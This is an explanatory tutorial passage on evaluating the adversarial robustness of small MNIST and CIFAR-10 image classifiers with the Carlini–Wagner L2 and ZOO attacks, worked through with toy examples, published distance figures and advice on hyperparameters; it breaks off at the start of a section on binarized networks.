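# Testing small image classifiers with the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and the ZOO attack

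## What the two attacks measure

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "7" for a handwritten digit or "frog" for a photograph. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many simple arithmetic steps. Training on labelled pictures sets the network's weights, the constants used in that arithmetic. Around 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for a person to notice can make such a network return the wrong label (NIST, 2025). They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

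The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and the ZOO attack both search for adversarial examples. Each starts with an image that the classifier labels correctly and looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel it. A successful run produces an altered image and the size of the change. A tester can measure the classifier's robustness by collecting these sizes over several hundred images. Large changes suggest a robust classifier, but they can also result from a poor search, and much of the skill in running the test is in working out which is the cause.

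### From pixels to a label

A greyscale picture reaches the network as a list of numbers, one per pixel, running from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour picture takes three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The network turns this list into one score for each class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers, negative ones included. A last step, the softmax function, turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

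pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

For three classes with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, softmax takes the exponentials, 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and divides each by their sum, about 11.21, to give probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier returns the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit because softmax preserves their order. An attack can therefore work on either set of numbers. Carlini–Wagner uses the logits, and ZOO uses the probabilities.

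Suppose one pixel gets slightly brighter. Every logit shifts a little, some up and some down, and the rate at which a logit shifts is its derivative with respect to that pixel. The gradient with respect to the input is the full list of these rates, one for each number in the picture. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights while holding the pictures fixed; an attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. Back propagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, produces the whole list in one backward pass through the network. An attacker can use the list to choose which pixels to change and in which direction. But back propagation needs the weights, and *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) points out that most real-world systems do not release them.

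### Adversarial examples and L2 distance

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it, and the perturbation is the difference between the changed input and the original. Both attacks measure the size of the perturbation by its L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) use pixel values from 0 to 1, so changing a single greyscale pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1.0. Software that keeps pixels on the 0-to-255 scale gives distances 255 times as large, so the scale is worth checking first when a published figure looks odd.

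A toy classifier with three pixels and two classes, A and B, shows the gradient and the distance at work. Say the logit of A exceeds the logit of B by

2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 1.3

For the picture (0.5, 0.5, 0.7) this lead is 1.0 − 0.5 + 1.4 − 1.3 = 0.6, so the classifier returns A. The gradient of the lead is (2, −1, 2). To shrink the lead efficiently, an attack should darken the first and third pixels and brighten the second by half as much. The perturbation (−0.133, +0.067, −0.133) brings the lead to zero, and its L2 distance is

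√(0.0178 + 0.0044 + 0.0178) = √0.04 = 0.2

Just beyond that, the label changes to B. No shorter perturbation can change it, because the gradient of a linear function gives the direction of steepest descent. A less effective attack that changed only the first pixel would have to lower it from 0.5 to just below 0.2, a distance of about 0.3. The result would also be an adversarial example, but a tester who saw only that one would think the image 50% more robust than it is.

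Real networks are not linear, so their gradient changes as the picture changes. An attack therefore has to take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. It can end up at a point where every small step makes the result worse, even though a closer adversarial example exists elsewhere.

The L2 distance stays small when a change is spread thinly over many pixels. Shifting all 784 pixels of a small digit image by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of 0.05 × 28 = 1.4, not much more than flipping a single pixel completely. L0 instead counts the pixels that changed, and L∞ takes the largest change to any one of them. Carlini and Wagner built an attack for each of the three distances and did not choose a best one, because none matches human perception perfectly. A result in L2 may not hold under the other two.

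### What the attacker can see, and what it wants

A white-box attack has access to the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Few outsiders have that much access, but NIST says the main reason to analyse such attacks is to test a system against the worst-case adversary. Someone testing their own classifier already has the weights. A black-box attack submits images to the model and uses only the outputs. Each pass of an image through the model is one query. NIST separates black-box attacks that receive scores from those that receive only the final label. ZOO needs the probability of every class, so it cannot work with an interface that returns only a label such as "frog".

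Carlini and Wagner designed their white-box attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that retrains the network. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner suspected that this drop was due more to weak attacks than to a strong defence, so they built stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried on the defended networks.

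ZOO is designed for attackers who cannot access a model's gradients. Before ZOO, such attackers usually trained a substitute, a second network that imitates the hidden one, and attacked that instead, but many of the resulting adversarial examples fail against the hidden model. Chen and colleagues removed the substitute by estimating the hidden model's gradients from its output probabilities, and used the estimates to solve nearly the same optimisation problem that Carlini and Wagner had posed.

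Attacks also differ in what counts as success. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class, such as getting a 7 classified as a 3, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Each picture in a ten-class problem has nine possible targets, and some are much closer than others. On their CIFAR-10 network, described below, Carlini and Wagner measured a mean L2 distance of 0.17 when they kept the easiest target for each picture, 0.33 when they chose the target at random, and 0.51 when they kept the hardest. The network and the attack were the same in all three cases, so two published distances are comparable only if the testers chose targets in the same way.

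*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares attacks under equal conditions, sorts them into two families. A fixed-budget attack receives a permitted perturbation size, written ε, and searches for a misclassification within it. Testers score it by its attack success rate, the share of attacked images for which it found an adversarial example. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and testers have usually scored it by the mean or median distance. Carlini–Wagner and ZOO are both minimum-norm attacks. In the toy example, the smallest such perturbation has size 0.2, so a fixed-budget attack could succeed with ε = 0.25 but not with ε = 0.15. Knowing this minimum tells testers whether a fixed-budget attack could succeed at any given ε.

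### The two small networks

The small classifiers are primarily two networks that Carlini and Wagner trained and that Chen and colleagues reused for ZOO. One classifies images from MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Each image is 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The other classifies images from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Each photograph is 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers.

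Both networks have the same architecture. They start with four convolutional layers, which slide 3 × 3 filters across the image, and a pooling step after each pair of these layers halves the width and height. Two fully connected layers follow, and then a softmax over ten classes.

| | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image | 784 | 3,072 |
| Filters in the four convolutional layers | 32, 32, 64, 64 | 64, 64, 128, 128 |
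| Units in the two fully connected layers | 200, 200 | 256, 256 |
| Clean accuracy | 99.5% | 80% |
| Mean L2 distance, random target | 1.76 | 0.33 |

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. The 80% on CIFAR-10 was poor even for 2016, when the best networks reached 95%. Carlini and Wagner kept the weaker design to match the networks that the inventors of defensive distillation had used to test it. The network had also largely memorised its training images, scoring 98% on them. It is a fair example of a small undefended classifier from 2016, but its results are little evidence of what a good one can do today.

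The low clean accuracy also makes the average distance lower over all test pictures than over only those the network classified correctly. A picture the network already gets wrong needs no change, so its distance is zero. Carlini and Wagner note that for a classifier with 80% accuracy, this happens in 20% of cases with the easiest-target attack.

The table's L2 distance of 1.76 for digits, spread evenly over 784 pixel values, changes each by about 0.06, or 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. For CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about 0.006, or a step and a half. Because of this difference, one value of ε cannot serve for both datasets. The figures do not establish that the digit network is ten times as robust in general, since the images differ in size and content, and digits are mostly plain black and white.

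### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, and anyone can confirm it by running the altered picture through the model and measuring its distance from the original. A failed attack does not rule out such an example, because a better search might have found one.

The same asymmetry holds for the distances. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the distance a minimum-norm attack returns for a picture is never less than the true minimum. This holds as long as the tester checks that the altered picture is a valid image and that the model misclassifies it. The clumsy attack on the toy classifier, for example, returned 0.3 when the true minimum was 0.2.

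The same argument applies to a whole test set. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images still classified correctly when perturbations up to size ε are allowed. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples within ε for 30 of those 90, robust accuracy at ε is at most 60% and could be as low as zero. A stronger attack can only lower this upper bound, bringing it closer to the true value. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that stronger attacks tend to require more computation.

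A lower bound on true robust accuracy has to come from methods other than attacks, such as verification, which tries to prove mathematically that no adversarial example exists within ε of a given picture. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) combines verification with attacks, using the verified share of pictures as the lower bound and the attack's result as the upper bound. Exact verification is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast on every case as networks grow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the resulting choice between approximating the answer and doing the much longer computation for a complete one. Most testers use only attacks, so they get only an upper bound.

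Exact verification can measure how far an attack's upper bound is above the true value, on networks small enough for it. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) did this for one MNIST classifier and L∞ changes of up to 0.1. It showed that adversarial examples existed for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. Across the paper's MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack, so some images that survived the attack were still vulnerable.

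In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested how close the Carlini–Wagner method comes to finding the nearest adversarial example. They trained a tiny MNIST network with about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy, then attacked ten images towards each of the nine wrong digits. For each of the 90 results, a verifier searched for closer adversarial examples until it could prove that none remained. They measured L∞ and L1 distances because the verifier could not handle L2. Under L∞, the verifier finished 38 of the 90 cases before running out of time. In those cases, the attack's mean distance was 0.042, compared with a true minimum of 0.038. The verifier reduced the distance by about 12% per case on average.

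That is a good result for the attack, but it comes from a very small network, uses a different distance metric, and covers only the cases that the verifier could finish. Results also varied widely around the average. In many instances, the true minimum distance was 30% or 40% below what the attack found. Carlini and colleagues traced these misses to gradient descent, which had started in a direction away from the closest adversarial example and converged on a worse one. Restarting from random nearby points did not help much.

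## How the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack finds a small perturbation

### Turning a constraint into a penalty

The problem behind the attack is easy to write down. For an image x and a chosen wrong class t, Carlini and Wagner want the perturbation δ that

minimises ‖δ‖₂
subject to C(x + δ) = t, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the L2 distance, and C(x + δ) is the label that the network returns for the altered image.

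Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most reduces some quantity. It cannot solve this problem directly because a label does not change gradually. The toy classifier labels the picture A as long as A scores highest, then switches to B as soon as B scores higher. The slope of the label is zero almost everywhere, so the attack has no direction to follow.

A limit on size would be much easier to handle. If an altered image drifts further than ε from the original, an attack can simply pull it back to distance ε. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that no such simple correction exists for a constraint on the model's prediction. The usual way round is to replace the constraint with a penalty. Let f be a function that is positive when the network returns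 some other class, and zero or negative when it returns t. The attack then minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term grows as the image moves away from the original, and the second shrinks as the target class's score rises relative to the scores of the other classes. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. Squaring the distance gives the first term a well-defined gradient at δ = 0, where the attack starts, without changing which adversarial example is closest.

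Szegedy and colleagues had already used a penalty of this kind. Their f was typically cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of a given class and the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty but changed f, the optimiser and the way of keeping pixels in range.

In the toy classifier, A leads B by 0.6, and a change of size r in the best direction cuts that lead by 3r. If f is the lead itself, cut off at zero, the attack minimises

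r² + c · max(0.6 − 3r, 0)

With c = 0.1, the minimum is at r = 0.15, where class A still leads by 0.15, so the attack fails. Once c exceeds 0.133, the minimum is at r = 0.2, the true smallest perturbation, and it stays there however large c becomes. On real networks, however, a large c makes the early steps depend on f and not on the distance, so the attack tends to settle on an example further from the original than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to look for the smallest c that works.

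### The loss on the logits

The f that they chose is

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where x′ is the altered image and Z(x′)ᵢ is its logit for class i. The inner part takes the highest logit among the other classes and subtracts the target's. The sign of this difference settles whether the target wins, as Chen and colleagues note when they reuse the formula in ZOO.

With the earlier logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the network returns class 1. If κ is zero, f = 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 when the target is class 2, and f = 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9 when the target is class 3. If the target is class 2 and the logits some iterations later are 1.2, 1.5 and 0.3, the network returns class 2 and f = max(1.2 − 1.5, 0) = 0. Raising the class 2 logit further would not lower f. Only the distance term still has a slope, and it pulls the image back towards the original until the class 1 logit again matches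 the class 2 logit. The image ends up moving back and forth around the boundary between the two classes, where the closest adversarial examples are.

The confidence margin κ is how far the target's logit must lead the largest other logit before f stops falling. With κ = 1 in the same example, f would be −0.3 and could still fall to −1, so the attack would keep increasing class 2's lead. Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero when they measure distances, and raise it to find adversarial examples that also fool a second network.

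A positive margin κ requires a larger perturbation. In the toy classifier, κ = 0.3 raises the smallest perturbation from 0.2 to 0.3. The formula alone does not guarantee this margin, although *EAD* (2017), which uses the same loss with a different distance penalty, describes κ as guaranteeing it. With c = 0.15, the toy minimum is at r = 0.225, where B leads by only 0.075. Carlini's program *l2_attack.py* (2016) checks the margin separately. It subtracts κ from the target's logit and accepts the image only if the target still has the highest score.

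For an untargeted attack, the formula turns round. With y as the correct class,

f(x′) = max( Z(x′)ᵧ − max over i ≠ y of Z(x′)ᵢ , −κ )

With κ = 0, the untargeted loss reaches zero as soon as any wrong class's score equals the correct class's score. On the small networks, Carlini and Wagner instead ran the targeted attack against each of the nine wrong classes and kept the result closest to the original image. This takes longer, but they think it is often more accurate.

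### Seven candidate losses

Carlini and Wagner picked the logit difference by experiment. They tried seven versions of f, each with three methods of keeping pixels in range, on 1,000 random MNIST instances. Every attack ran for 20 binary search steps of 10,000 iterations, or 200,000 updates. The table gives the results for the tanh method, which they went on to use.

| Loss | What it measures | Mean L2 distance, random target | Success, random target | Success, hardest target |
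|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | The usual training loss | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
| Probability difference | Highest other probability minus the target's, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% | 18% |
| Smoothed probability difference | The same with a rounded corner | 3.47 | 44% | 17% |
| Probability shortfall | How far the target's probability is below 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% | 24% |
| Log probability | Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% | 100% |
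| Logit difference | Highest other logit minus the target's, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% | 100% |
| Smoothed logit difference | The same with a rounded corner | 3.53 | 100% | 100% |

The means cover only successful attacks, which is why the probability difference appears to come first with 3.22. It failed on 56% of the instances, presumably the harder ones. Among the losses that never failed, the logit difference gave the shortest distance. Cross-entropy, which earlier work had recommended most often, gave distances 25% longer. The ranking was the same on CIFAR-10. In an earlier draft of the paper, Carlini and Wagner compared untargeted versions of the seven losses and found a wider gap, with 2.03 for cross-entropy and 1.11 for the logit difference.

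The table is more reliable as a ranking than for its exact figures. Its distances are about twice those that the same paper gives for the finished attack on MNIST (3.47 against 1.76 for a random target), and Carlini and Wagner do not explain why. If the table lists squared distances, that would account for some of the difference, since 1.76² is about 3.1, but the hardest-target figures, 6.03 and 2.60, do not fit that explanation.

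The printed formulas also have sign errors. Minimising the cross-entropy formula would lower the target's probability, and the log probability formula takes the logarithm of a negative number. With the signs corrected, the two losses would differ only by a constant, which cannot move the minimum, yet the distances were 4.35 and 3.58. Something else must have differed between the two runs, so the 25% gap is weaker evidence against cross-entropy than it looks.

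### Why cross-entropy has no single good c

The theoretical case against cross-entropy is clearer. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from each of the first 1,000 test images in both datasets to its adversarial example, and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly along the way (correlation above 0.9). The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat around the original image and steep near the boundary.

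A loss that follows this curve hardly changes at first. The attack moves the image only if c is larger than 1 divided by the slope of the loss. When Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the probability shortfall needed an average c of 10⁶. The slope then grows exponentially as the image leaves its starting point, and with c that large, the loss term far outweighs the distance term.

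For cross-entropy, they measured an average slope of 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A two-class network reproduces both figures. Suppose an untargeted attack tries to raise the cross-entropy of the correct class, which leads by L in logits. The slope with respect to that lead has size

1 / (1 + exp(L))

The slope is about 0.0000008 (2⁻²⁰) at a lead of 14 and exactly 0.5 at a lead of zero. A constant c large enough to change the image at the start is therefore about half a million times too large at the boundary. The logit difference has a slope of 1 throughout, so the same c can work from start to finish.

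In a targeted attack, cross-entropy keeps pushing the image further after its label has changed. The attack minimises the negative logarithm of the target's probability, and the slope of this loss is close to 1 at the start and still 0.5 at the boundary. In the toy classifier with c = 1, the minimum is at a distance of 0.47 with cross-entropy and 0.2 with the logit difference. Cross-entropy gives 0.2 only at c = 0.267, and the right value of c differs from image to image. Carlini and Wagner describe the typical outcome in their draft as "very strong, but very distant, adversarial examples".

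The problem comes from combining cross-entropy with a fixed penalty, and attacks without that penalty can use cross-entropy without difficulty. Rony and colleagues use it in an attack that has no constant c. They rescale every gradient to the same length, then shrink the perturbation if the current image fools the network and enlarge it if it doesn't.

### Keeping pixels in range

The simplest way to keep every pixel between 0 and 1 is projected gradient descent, which clips any out-of-range value after each step. This can work poorly with optimisers that use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, because the momentum does not account for the changes that clipping makes to the image.

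Clipped gradient descent lets the stored values go outside the range and clips them only on the way into the network. A stored value of 1.3 enters the network as 1.0, so a small change to it doesn't affect the logits. The slope of f is zero there, so the gradient doesn't show that a much lower value would help.

The method that Carlini and Wagner adopted is a change of variables. The attack adjusts a new number wᵢ for each pixel, and computes the pixel from it:

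x′ᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The attack writes each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2. Since tanh(w) lies between −1 and 1 for any real w, the pixel always stays between 0 and 1. A pixel of 0.7 corresponds to w = 0.42. Adding 1 to w raises the pixel to 0.945, and adding another 10 does not push it past 1. Because w can be any real number, the attack doesn't need an optimiser that handles bounds.

For the logit-difference loss and a random target, the mean distance was 3.47 with tanh, 4.11 with clipped gradient descent and 3.41 with projected gradient descent. The experiment therefore does not show that tanh produces closer adversarial examples than both other methods. Carlini and Wagner conclude that, for the best losses, the method of keeping pixels in range matters less than the choice of loss.

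The change of variables also causes a problem for pictures with pure black and white pixels, such as digits. The slope of the pixel with respect to w is 2x′(1 − x′), which is 0.5 for mid-grey and zero for pure black and pure white, where w would have to be infinite. Carlini avoids infinite values by shrinking the range very slightly, so a pure black pixel starts at about w = −7.6, where the slope is a million times smaller than at mid-grey.

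Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, helps here because it divides the step for each w by the size of that w's recent gradients. But it still moves w by at most a few times the learning rate per iteration. At Carlini's default rate of 0.01, a black background pixel is still practically black after 100 iterations and takes hundreds to brighten noticeably. A short run on MNIST therefore mainly changes the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes, and can easily miss a closer adversarial example.

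Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. Both found solutions as good as Adam's but took much longer, nearly ten times as long according to the earlier draft.

### The algorithm step by step

For one image and one target class, Carlini's program works as follows:

1. Convert each pixel of the original image to its value of w.
2. Choose a small starting value for c.
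3. Set the change in w to zero, and clear Adam's record of earlier gradients.
4. Convert w back into an image and pass it through the network to get the logits.
5. Compute the squared L2 distance from the original, plus c times f.
6. If the target leads by the margin κ and the image is closer than any earlier success, store it.
7. Compute the gradient of the total with respect to w by back propagation, and let Adam update w.
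8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 until the iterations run out.
9. Lower c if this run found an adversarial example, or raise it if not. Then go back to step 3.
10. After the last binary search step, return the closest stored image.

The attack has to save successful images during the run because the image keeps crossing the classifier's decision boundary, and the last one may no longer fool the classifier. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a widely used library of attacks, gives the same rule of keeping the successful image with the smallest perturbation.

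According to the instructions that Carlini published with the code as *nn robust attacks* (2016), the model should return its output without softmax. If a tester leaves softmax in place, the program gives no error message but computes f from probabilities, which makes f the probability difference from the table above. That loss failed on more than half of the MNIST instances, and a tester could easily mistake those failures for robustness.

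The program also takes pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 rather than from 0 to 1, a shift that does not affect distances. When every run fails for an image, the program returns a uniform mid-grey picture. A script that computes distances without checking labels will record the distance to that picture as if the attack had succeeded.

### Restarts and rounding

The paper describes two further techniques that the released program leaves out. One is restarting from random points, which reduces the risk of getting stuck at a local minimum, where no small step helps. Carlini and Wagner took the distance r from the original image to the closest adversarial example found so far, picked random starting points within r of the original, and ran the descent again from each. According to the earlier draft, this cut distances by 12% on average.

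Random restarts helped much less in the later comparison with a verifier. When Carlini and colleagues started with a small step towards the true closest example, gradient descent then found it, but an attacker does not know that direction. They also found that when the attack did badly on an image for one target, it often did badly for others. On a network trained to resist attacks, the true L∞ minimum for one picture of a 9 was between 21% and 47% below the attack's result, depending on the target. Attacking all nine targets and keeping the closest result therefore does little to protect against a bad starting point.

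The attack works with continuous pixel values, but image files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so Carlini and Wagner round each pixel to the nearest level at the end. If rounding undoes the misclassification, they search for a nearby valid image by changing one pixel at a time. This search never failed in their experiments. All their reported success rates are for rounded images.

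Rounding pixel values matters far more for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. If each value falls at random between two adjacent levels, the rounding errors on a CIFAR-10 image produce an L2 distance of about 0.06, more than a third of the mean distance to the easiest target, 0.17. On an MNIST digit, the errors produce a distance of about 0.03, compared with a mean of 1.36. Anyone who uses the released program on colour images should round the results and run them through the network again before measuring the distance.

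### Distances on the two small networks

Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. It found an adversarial example every time, for every choice of target. For comparison, they also ran DeepFool, an earlier L2 attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in *DeepFool* (2015). DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, takes the shortest step to a class boundary, computed as in the toy example, and repeats until the label changes. Because DeepFool is untargeted, its distances should be compared with the Carlini–Wagner distances for the easiest target.

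Rony and colleagues later repeated the test on networks with the same architectures and training settings. The table shows the mean L2 distances from both papers.

| | MNIST, Carlini and Wagner | MNIST, Rony and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10, Rony and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest target (Rony and colleagues: untargeted) | 1.36 | 1.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Random target (Rony and colleagues: average over all targets) | 1.76 | 1.95 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
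| Hardest target | 2.60 | 2.54 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| DeepFool | 2.11 | 1.97 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

In the original test, DeepFool's perturbations were 55% larger than Carlini–Wagner's on MNIST and five times as large on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner had written their own implementation of DeepFool. When Rony and colleagues repeated the comparison with an existing one, DeepFool's mean distance on CIFAR-10 was only 16% longer than Carlini–Wagner's. On MNIST, DeepFool failed on a quarter of the images within its 100 iterations. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's mean distance was 0.51, compared with 0.13 for Carlini–Wagner. DeepFool's results seem to depend heavily on the network, and perhaps on the implementation, so its score alone is a poor guide to how robust a model is.

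The repeat by Rony and colleagues matched Carlini–Wagner's own distances more closely, but not exactly. For a random target, the mean distance was 11% higher on MNIST and 15% lower on CIFAR-10. For the hardest target on CIFAR-10, it was 23% lower. None of these networks had a defence. The CIFAR-10 network in the repeat was more accurate (85.5% against 80%), and Rony and colleagues also ran the attack in a different software framework. A 10 or 20% gap in mean distance between two published models is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust.

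Perturbations of this size are hard to see. Carlini and Wagner judged almost all of the altered digits visually indistinguishable from the originals. One of the few exceptions was a 7 that the network classified as a 6. They could not tell any of the altered CIFAR-10 photographs from the originals. They also started the attack from an all-black and an all-white picture, which the network already classified as a 1 and an 8, and targeted each digit in turn. The attack reached target classes without producing a recognisable digit in any of the pictures.

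Newer attacks outperform Carlini–Wagner when computing time is limited. The benchmark by Cinà and colleagues limited attacks to about 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes. On one model, the best of four Carlini–Wagner implementations had an optimality score of 79, while the leading attack scored 95.8. This score measures how close an attack comes to the best results of all the tested attacks combined. The four implementations also differed widely in how often they succeeded, finding adversarial examples for 51.4%, 59.8%, 94.8% and 99.3% of the images.

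## Choosing the constant, search steps and iterations for Carlini–Wagner

Before running the attack, a tester has to choose a starting value for c, the number of binary search steps, the number of iterations in each step, and the learning rate. Extra steps and iterations only make the attack slower, but with too few, the attack returns perturbations that are larger than necessary or finds none, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

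That cost is easy to estimate. Each binary search step is a complete run of the optimiser, so for one image and one target

updates = binary search steps × iterations

Each update takes one forward and one backward pass. Five search steps of 1,000 iterations each make 5,000 updates, or 10,000 queries if each pass counts as one. Attacking all nine wrong classes takes 90,000 queries, and each restart adds the same number again.

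### The smallest constant that works

A classifier with two pixels is enough to follow the whole search by hand. Suppose the correct class leads by

3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.4

For the image (0.6, 0.4), the lead is 1.8 + 1.6 − 2.4 = 1.0. The gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so a change of size s in the best direction cuts the lead by 5s. The true minimum distance is therefore 0.2, and the changed image is (0.48, 0.24).

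For a given c, the attack minimises

s² + c · max(1 − 5s, 0)

While the correct class leads, the slope of this sum is 2s − 5c, which is zero at s = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, the attack settles at s = 0.1, halfway to the boundary, and more iterations will not move it further. The boundary is at s = 0.2, and the attack reaches it only if 2.5c is at least 0.2, so it fails for every c below 0.08. For every larger c, the minimum is at the boundary.

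The same calculation for a lead L and a gradient of length g gives a threshold of c = 2L/g², so the right c depends on the network and the image. With the same lead, a gradient half as long makes the threshold four times as high. Networks that resist attack often have shallow gradients, so a c that works on an undefended network can be too small for a defended one.

Pixel scale matters even more. If the program measures distances on the 0-to-255 scale, the threshold in the example rises from 0.08 to about 5,200, a factor of 255². A tester who forgets to rescale the pixels can easily run out of search steps before c is large enough.

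### Tracing the binary search

Carlini's program multiplies c by ten after each failure until a run succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded. If every run has enough iterations to converge, the search on the two-pixel example, starting from c = 0.01, goes as follows.

| Search step | c | Distance reached | Lead remaining | Result |
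|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.875 | Fails |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | Succeeds |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.1375 | 0.3125 | Fails |
| 4 | 0.0775 | 0.194 | 0.031 | Fails |
| 5 | 0.08875 | 0.2 | 0 | Succeeds |

With only one search step, a tester would have no adversarial example and might record the image as robust at any distance. The second step finds the true minimum. The other three narrow the range for c to 0.0775–0.08875 but don't improve the distance, because this classifier is linear and every c above 0.08 leads to the same point.

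On a real network, the later steps do matter. Carlini and Wagner ran the logit-difference loss on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1, the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1, it always succeeded, but the adversarial examples were further from the original images, as expected when the loss outweighs the distance in the early iterations.

The smallest working c is a good choice, but a larger c sometimes finds a closer adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner found that in 70% of cases the smallest working c gave a distance within 5% of the best for any c, and in 98% of cases within 30%. It is therefore better to keep the closest adversarial example from all the search steps, as Carlini's program does, than just the one from the last successful step.

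The starting value matters little if there are plenty of search steps. *l2 attack*, a modified copy of Carlini's program, starts at 0.001, which would add one failed step to the table above. Starting too high also uses up steps, because the search then has to halve c repeatedly. With only a few steps, a low start can keep c from getting high enough. Five steps from 0.001 can take c no higher than 10, so the attack will fail on an image that needs c = 20.

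### Iterations and learning rate

The values in the table hold if each run converges. The number of iterations this takes depends on the learning rate. This example uses plain gradient descent because it is easier to follow by hand than Adam. With c = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, each iteration changes s to 0.98s + 0.005. The image crosses the boundary at iteration 80, at a distance of 0.2003 from the original.

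After 50 iterations it has only reached 0.159, and the correct class still leads by 0.2. The run counts as a failure even though c is large enough. The binary search raises c after every failure, so it next tries c = 1. Too few iterations can therefore make the search settle on a larger c than necessary. In this example, a limit of 50 iterations raises the smallest working c from 0.08 to about 0.126. On a real network, the larger c can lead to a more distant adversarial example.

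| Learning rate | Iterations to cross the boundary | Closest distance found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 804 | 0.200 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.207 |

A low learning rate needs many more iterations, while a high one moves the image across the boundary quickly but then makes it jump back and forth in large steps, never landing close to the boundary. In the example, a rate of 0.1 leaves the result about 3% too far away no matter how long the attack runs.

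Adam rescales each step, so it behaves differently in detail, but it still needs many iterations. Carlini and Wagner report that it came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations 92% of the time, but they ran 10,000. At that rate, about 80 images in a test of 1,000 would still have noticeably too large a distance after 1,000 iterations. Digits need particular care because their black background pixels change slowly.

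Rony and colleagues consider the attack impractical for training because it needs so many iterations. A test has to run only once, so a high iteration count is easier to accept.

### Early stopping and restarts

Most programs can end a run before it has used all its iterations. How much this reduces accuracy depends on the stopping rule. Stopping when the total loss no longer falls is fairly safe, though the loss can level off for a while and then fall again. Stopping at the first misclassification is riskier.

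In the two-pixel example with c = 1, the image crosses the boundary at iteration 5 and lands at 0.240, which is 20% too far. The loss term is then zero, so the distance term pulls the image back by 2% per iteration, and nine iterations later it is at 0.2003. A program that stopped at the first success would return 0.240. With c = 0.1, the image crosses so slowly that stopping at the first success would add almost nothing to the distance. Stopping at the first success therefore does the most harm when c is too large.

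Restarts guard against a different problem, a run that settles in a poor local minimum. They cannot help in the example, which has only one minimum. Their benefit on real networks is uncertain, as the tests described earlier show.

Testers who want restarts usually have to write them, because the documented settings of the four libraries described below include none for this attack. A restart has to change the starting point while still measuring the perturbation from the original image. Adding noise to the image before passing it to the library doesn't work, because the library would then measure the perturbation from the noisy image.

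### A gain that disappeared after 1,000 iterations

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, give an example of how a short run can mislead. They attacked MNIST networks whose hidden-layer weights and activations are all +1 or −1, which saves memory and computing time. They also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. For each network, they aimed the Carlini–Wagner attack at all nine wrong digits for every test image, 90,000 attacks in all.

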